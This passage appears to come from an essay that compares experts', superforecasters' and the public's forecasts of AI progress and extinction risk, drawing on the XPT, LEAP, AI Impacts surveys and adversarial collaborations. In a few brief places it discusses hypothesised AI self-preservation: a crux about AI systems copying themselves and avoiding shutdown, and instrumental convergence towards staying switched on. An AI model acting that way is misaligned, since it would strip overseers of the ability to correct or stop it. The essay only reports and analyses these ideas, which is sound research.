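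The trial also gave forecasters a rare chance to revise their estimates of risk. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters who had predicted the trial's results best started with a somewhat lower median, 0.18%, but their estimates still ranged widely.

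### LEAP's early results

The XPT asked its questions before ChatGPT came out. LEAP, which began in June 2025, repeats the comparison with more AI specialists and newer questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the expert professions.

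The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They may have put in less effort than the superforecasters, who wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for the experts. The two groups mostly gave similar forecasts, but where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

The public expected less AI progress than experts did. In the first surveys, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. To see whether careless answers explained the difference, Murphy and colleagues grouped members of the public by how accurately they had forecast in other studies. The better forecasters didn't consistently expect more or less progress than the worse ones.

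An early LEAP question asked panellists what share of the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of each kind of progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised this because someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's own post, readers thanked the institute for correcting its report.

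The institute does not yet appear to have published an accuracy comparison of LEAP's three groups like the one for the XPT, but AI progress has already exceeded some forecasts. The median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the median member of the public expected 50%. In September 2026 QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier. A system that can do that would very probably exceed 75% on the easier problems, so both groups expected too little progress, though the experts were closer.

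The experts made a similar mistake about programming. In a survey in November and December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The error was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would mean solving about two. A reader commented on the institute's report that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems AI systems had already solved. The experts still underestimated the best single system, which was the subject of the question.

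The survey of April and May 2026 gives a fuller comparison of the three groups. It asked about the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. METR, which publishes these measurements, put the record at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts:

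| | Record at the end of 2026 | Year the record reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The result exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and came close to the other two groups' forecasts.

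Extending the recent trend would have given a higher forecast. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of task AI could complete at this success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, that implies about six hours by the end of the year. The trend may not hold, and METR already considers its tasks too short to measure the strongest systems reliably, so there may be no clear final result. But if it does hold, all three groups will have done worse than someone who extended the trend.

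The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was only 24 minutes below the experts', but the public expected eight hours to be reached seven years later than the experts did. Most people can adjust a recent figure upwards, but find it harder to see how quickly repeated doubling adds up. A briefing could explain that in a few minutes, so this part of the experts' lead may be easy to teach.

The superforecasters, who were more doubtful than the experts in 2022, now expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. They had also changed their minds more about AI in general. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters' doubts in 2022 are no longer a good guide to their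 current views, though updating quickly is only good if the evidence justifies it.

In its May and June 2026 survey, LEAP asked about the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If the experts are right, the public is underestimating this danger, which critics of public participation might not expect. No outcome yet shows who is right, but experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035.

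The same survey included a question on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Forecasters who expected governments to intervene soon were broadly right, but the event they were asked about has not yet happened.

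## Why superforecasters and specialists differ on extinction risk

The XPT's specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, but their estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe and extinction by 2100 differed widely. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

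| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is about 37 for 2050 and about 200 for 2030, so in proportion the two groups disagree most about the near future, where both think the risk is small.

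AI produced the widest disagreement of any threat in the tournament when measured in percentage points, but nuclear weapons produced nearly as wide a gap in proportion. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median forecast for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55% for specialists and 0.074% for superforecasters, a ratio of about seven. Specialists may therefore give higher figures for reasons that have little to do with AI in particular. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for specialists in their own fields and 1% for superforecasters. The public sample's median was 5%, but it depended heavily on how the institute worded the question.

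### Four months of argument

Despite the prizes for useful arguments, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

Participants also argued less than the tournament's four-month length suggests. About half of the specialists (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, whose notes often seemed hastily written. Replies often took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, who also took part, wrote that he had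 almost forgotten that some intelligent people dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and that he was unprepared to explain why he thought the technology was underrated.

Critics of the tournament concluded that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI. If so, their estimates might be low only because they had read too little about it.

### A second attempt with more time

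The institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study, which had 22 participants, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction through AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

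The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century the most important in history, and most of them attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

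Sceptical and concerned participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, mainly for reasons other than the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

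By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserved little weight without real examples. The concerned participants thought that survival required many things to go right, that nobody knew how to give AI systems reliably safe aims, and that competition would make developers careless.

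This is moderate evidence that superforecasters' low estimates do not come from ignorance of the arguments. It isn't conclusive, because the organisers chose sceptics who already had low estimates and good reasons for them, and who may be harder to persuade than other superforecasters. Adversarial collaborations on subjects other than AI can also fail to change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

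Members of a citizens' panel might likewise learn the specialists' arguments well enough to restate them and still reject their probabilities. Supporters of the competence objection might call that a failure to learn, but most of the sceptics in this study had proven forecasting records, and no outcome has shown that they were wrong.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics expected to worry more if the answer was yes, and concerned participants expected to worry less if it was no. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant,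 the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Sceptics could not have expected much more than this without being inconsistent. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1% now. They can think there is at most a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because a 20% chance would by itself contribute 0.2% to the average. Someone who starts at 25% has much more room to move in either direction.

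The two sides also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about whether researchers would learn to control AI systems' aims, while those for the sceptics were mostly about new lethal technologies and AI systems that actually tried to gain power. Near-term economic effects and many advances in capability, which dominate public discussion of AI, would have changed few minds. But participants in both groups expected to be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants trusted their peers' reasoning, but it could also reflect pressure to agree with their own group.

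### Near-agreement over a thousand years

Both sides expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The XPT's superforecasters had similar expectations. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they thought it roughly 75% likely that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

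The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. These forecasts are close partly because they cover more than extinction, so the 30% figure is not the sceptics' estimate of extinction risk.

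A follow-up survey of the XPT's participants shows a similar pattern for extinction alone. Among respondents, superforecasters had put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and AI specialists at 2%. When Hadshar and the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, those figures rose to 1% and 6%. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, they were 3% and 7%. The specialists' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' at first, but only a little over twice as high when participants assumed AGI by 2070 and forecast to 2200.

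Much of the dispute is about how soon danger would follow from capable AI. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to four disagreements: how long AI will take to far surpass people, how often it will develop aims that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. AI specialists probably have an advantage in judging the first two, but much less of one on the others.

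Both sides also relied on history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Superforecasters and specialists therefore both use base rates, but they disagree about which past cases resemble AI. Knowing how AI works only partly resolves that disagreement.

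The sceptics did not think the risk was negligible. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another said that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. When the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent threats to humanity, superforecasters and specialists both gave the largest share to AI. A citizens' panel might therefore be able to recommend action without deciding which group's estimate was right.

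### Who becomes a specialist

People who fear AI may be more likely to become AI specialists and to sign up for a tournament about human extinction. About 42% of the XPT's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The 42% figure covers experts in all fields, so the share among AI specialists may have been different.

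The forecasts also suggest that knowledge of AI does not fully explain the disagreement. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats too. Knowing how neural networks learn would not make someone more worried about nuclear war, but a pessimistic temperament or a general belief that institutions handle danger badly would.

But people may also choose a field because they have examined the evidence and found it alarming, so this kind of selection doesn't show that their estimates are too high. It also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, and their median estimates of the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction have been around 5%.

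### Tiny probabilities and weak incentives

Most people find it hard to express very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. People who have to give a percentage may look for a small number and settle on something like 1% or 5%. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. If asking for percentages raised the specialists' answers more than the superforecasters', that would explain part of the gap.

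Some superforecasters made the opposite mistake. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight of them answered exactly zero on each of four questions about extinction. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. However, these answers can't have moved the median of 88 forecasts much, and the two groups also disagreed when the probabilities were larger. In the 2023 study, the median estimate that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

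Participants also had little to gain from getting tiny probabilities right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Survival to 2100 would also do little to show who was right, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. It would favour the superforecasters, who implied a 99.62% chance of no extinction through AI, over the specialists, who implied 97%, by only 1.03 to 1. Alexander doesn't think weak incentives explain the result away. Carelessness alone would make both groups' answers more scattered but would not consistently make one group's higher.

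The XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, as a substitute for scoring the forecasts themselves. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The AI specialists in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the figure for superforecasters as a whole, though there were only five of these specialists. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know each other. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

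Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. They think people forecast less carefully when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They may be right, but someone who honestly expected AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would make the same pattern of forecasts. Overestimating other participants' worry shows poor judgement of people, not necessarily of AI.

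### Other skilled forecasters

Some skilled forecasters give higher estimates than the superforecasters did. Another comment under the XPT announcement discusses forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for their results in his contests. The commenter reports that two of these, Metaculus and Samotsvety (a small team with an excellent record), put the risk of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did, but admits that the sample is tiny and that many of these people belong to the same community.

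Hadshar reports that Metaculus forecasters at the time put the chance of an AI failure killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3.99%, and the chance of extinction at 1.9%. The extinction figure is five times the superforecasters' estimate and about two thirds of the AI specialists'. Several of the concerned participants in the 2023 study also had strong public records on short-range questions. Skilled forecasters can therefore reach very different estimates. Those who follow AI closely may worry more because they know more about it, or they may follow it because they were already worried. The same doubt applies to the specialists.

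### Whether scored results can settle it

The resolved AI questions favour the specialists. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the probability one group gave to a result that later happened by the probability the other group gave it. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. Someone who previously thought the two groups were equally likely to have the better view of AI progress should now put the specialists' chance at about 79%.

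The other three AI tests in the XPT give ratios of about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the results were independent, multiplying all four ratios would give 65 to 1 and raise the 79% to more than 98%, but they were not independent. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. Superforecasters who learned that AI had done surprisingly well on school mathematics would have raised their 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad, and specialists would have raised theirs too. The second ratio should use those revised forecasts, but the tournament didn't collect them.

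If Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the combined ratio would be only 3.7 to 1. The right ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65 to 1. Even 65 to 1 would be evidence only about who understands AI progress, not about who is right on extinction. Superforecasters who assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, so misjudging the speed of progress explains only part of their low estimates.

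The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But this does not prove that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. A score based on 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, and measurement error pushes correlations towards zero. Many of the questions were also about subjects other than AI, such as the price of hydrogen.

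Short-range questions also reveal little when both sides answer them the same way, because both sides then get the same scores, however much they disagree about 2100. The XPT's organisers compared the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-range indicators and found surprisingly high agreement.

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. Those most relevant to AI ask:

- whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists
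- when the first publicly known advanced AI appeared
- how much the United States spends on computer research and development
- what share of people in OECD countries, most of them rich, are in the labour force
- what share of American GDP comes from software and information services

Others cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, the share of electricity from solar and wind, health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, and casualties from nuclear weapons.

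The Bostrom question could shift the balance noticeably only if he affirms AGI by 2030. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so it would favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. Reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1. Most of the questions from the 2023 study also resolve that year. The results should show which side predicted the intervening years better, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust that side's estimate for 2100 as a result.

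## What disagreement among AI researchers shows

AI specialists also disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. People who have worked at the leading AI companies disagree too. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must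 be open to disproof. In the same article, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI system could carry out the delicate steps of making a deadly virus.

AI researchers who disagree sharply about the risk cannot all be nearly right, and sceptics of expertise conclude that specialists know no more about it than anyone else. But surveys are a better guide than press quotes to how far the field as a whole disagrees, because journalists tend to quote people with striking opinions.

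### Estimates of extinction risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey was the third by AI Impacts, after those of 2016 and 2022. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered this wording, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

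The mean (16.2%) is much higher than the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. Five researchers who said 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62% would also have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. In the survey itself, the half who gave the higher answers must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" are both true, so people on either side of the public argument can cite the one they prefer.

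Many researchers were also uncertain about their own views. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Murphy and colleagues found similar uncertainty in LEAP, where they attribute about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

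AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On the same question about extinction or loss of power, the median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian.

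Opinion changed less than the doubled median suggests. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents move up. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, so they are weak evidence of what researchers thought after the events of summer 2026.

The results of both surveys depend on who chose to reply. In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Korzekwa and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey that most groups replied at similar rates. That makes some kinds of bias less likely, but researchers with strong opinions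 about the future of AI may still have been more likely to reply.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys use two questions to ask when machines will surpass people. One asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when labour will be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

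| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, researchers had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made full automation seem more distant. Some may also have answered that question by estimating when employers would actually replace people, although they were instructed not to.

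A second comparison rules out differences in knowledge as the explanation. As in 2016, some researchers gave dates and others gave probabilities, and AI Impacts assigned them to these forms at random. The two groups should therefore have known about the same amount about AI. Yet the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the forecasts given as dates and 34 years away in those given as probabilities. The survey's main result, 2047, gives the two forms equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

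Wording alone doesn't explain the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023, since even the form of the question that tends to produce later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, and it was sensible for researchers to take them into account. But for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. These answers are not strictly inconsistent, because HLMI requires AI to master even the last and hardest task. Still, they suggest that many researchers revised a general impression of how fast AI was moving rather than working out the new date from individual tasks.

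Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey and has moved earlier in each survey since. Consistent forecasters should not keep revising in the same direction, but three revisions are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly to new evidence, and the first moved the date by only a year. Still, the pattern fits their earlier underestimate of progress in mathematics.

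Answers about extinction depend less on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, researchers in 2023 answered four different questions about outcomes of this kind. The median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. The share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged more widely, from 37.8% to 51.4%.

All four versions, however, describe a disaster and then ask for its probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' argument that this skews the result. Portfolio mentions a study that instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something they consider nearly certain. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers had substantial or extreme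 concern about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But the 3% and 10% figures, each seen alone, would give readers very different ideas of the field.

These effects weaken the claim that a specialist's estimate reflects detailed knowledge. If a change of wording can double the predicted time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), many researchers probably form their estimate only when asked, and they may have no settled view of the date even if they know a great deal about AI.

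### Familiarity with the arguments

AI researchers may disagree partly because many of them have never studied the risk. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that machine-learning researchers considered themselves moderately familiar with AI safety. But it defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could know that work well without knowing the arguments about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

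Field's 2025 survey asked 111 people, mostly academics with some industry engineers and a few AI safety researchers, how familiar they were with particular ideas. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any aim. Field reports that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit that figure.) For the AI alignment problem, which is how to make systems pursue the aims people intend, 33% knew at most the name, while no respondent was that unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms.

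Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who leaned towards the first view knew the safety literature least, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence.

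Field thinks that this gap in knowledge strongly influences how researchers assess the risk. If so, the extinction estimates of machine-learning researchers in general deserve less weight, because many have not considered the main arguments. A citizen who had spent a week on those arguments might then know some of them better than a published AI researcher does.

But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly. That would produce the same correlation even if reading changed nobody's mind. The 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants gives this explanation some support, because reading and discussion hardly changed the sceptics' estimates. However, most of those sceptics were superforecasters, and machine-learning researchers who meet the arguments for the first time may respond differently.

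The survey is also too small and too selective to settle the question. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. He recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme at Cambridge that he belonged to. There seem to have been only seven of them, since their average answer to each of his nine statements about AI is a multiple of one-seventh. They disagreed strongly with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

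The two clusters are also less distinct than they sound. Field found them by looking at which beliefs went together, and he counted correlations as low as 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must hold a mixture of the two views. Researchers from different groups also agreed on some points. 77% of respondents, including most of those who knew little about the theory, thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

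### What the disagreement is about

Some disputes concern the technology itself, which specialists should know best. In Field's survey, 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already existed, while 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, but its organisers gave everyone the same definition of AGI, so the respondents were disagreeing about whether present systems meet it.

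LEAP's experts differed just as much about mathematics. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question about the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

Where researchers work also seems to matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may have disagreed with the academics because they had seen systems that outsiders had not. They may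 also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. Researchers' backgrounds matter too, in ways that have even less to do with evidence. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the others did.

Other disputes are about AI's effects on the world. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth, employment and inequality. Participants first made forecasts without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. They then made forecasts for three scenarios, in which progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid, and said how likely each scenario was. This design makes it possible to separate disagreement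 about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about the economic effects of a given pace of progress.

Suppose Ann gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 4% a year if it happens and 2% if it does not, so her overall forecast is 2.4%. Bob expects the same growth in each case but thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, so he forecasts 3.2%. Carla agrees with Ann that rapid progress is 20% likely but expects it to bring growth of 10%, so she forecasts 3.6%. If all three assume rapid progress, Ann and Bob both forecast 4% and Carla forecasts 10%. The gap between Ann and Bob disappears, while the gap between Ann and Carla grows from 1.2 to 6 percentage points.

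A variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each kind of difference. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from the kind of difference that separates Ann and Carla. Forecasts also varied much more within groups than between them, so you could predict little about somebody's forecast from knowing that they were an economist or worked for an AI company.

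This supports the idea that specialists' advantage is partial. Knowing exactly how fast AI will improve would still leave most of this disagreement in place, and the people who study economic effects were divided about them too. But the scenarios described AI only up to 2030, so people who disagreed about its effects in 2050 may partly have disagreed about what AI will be able to do by then. The study was also about the economy, whereas the sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 argued about extinction, and two of their four main disagreements were largely technical.

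### Agreement on a panel of 272

Delphi studies are meant to reduce disagreement by having experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The panel's average was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In the table of the most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

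That narrow interval describes only the uncertainty about the panel's average. The true risk could lie well outside it, and so could many individual experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also point out that experts may have had different disasters in mind. Two experts could both have written 20% and appeared to agree, even if one imagined a $100 billion cyberattack and the other an engineered plague.

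The figures are also hard to believe together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply that number. But Tetlock's experts also gave separate scenarios probabilities that added up to too much, and something similar may have happened here.

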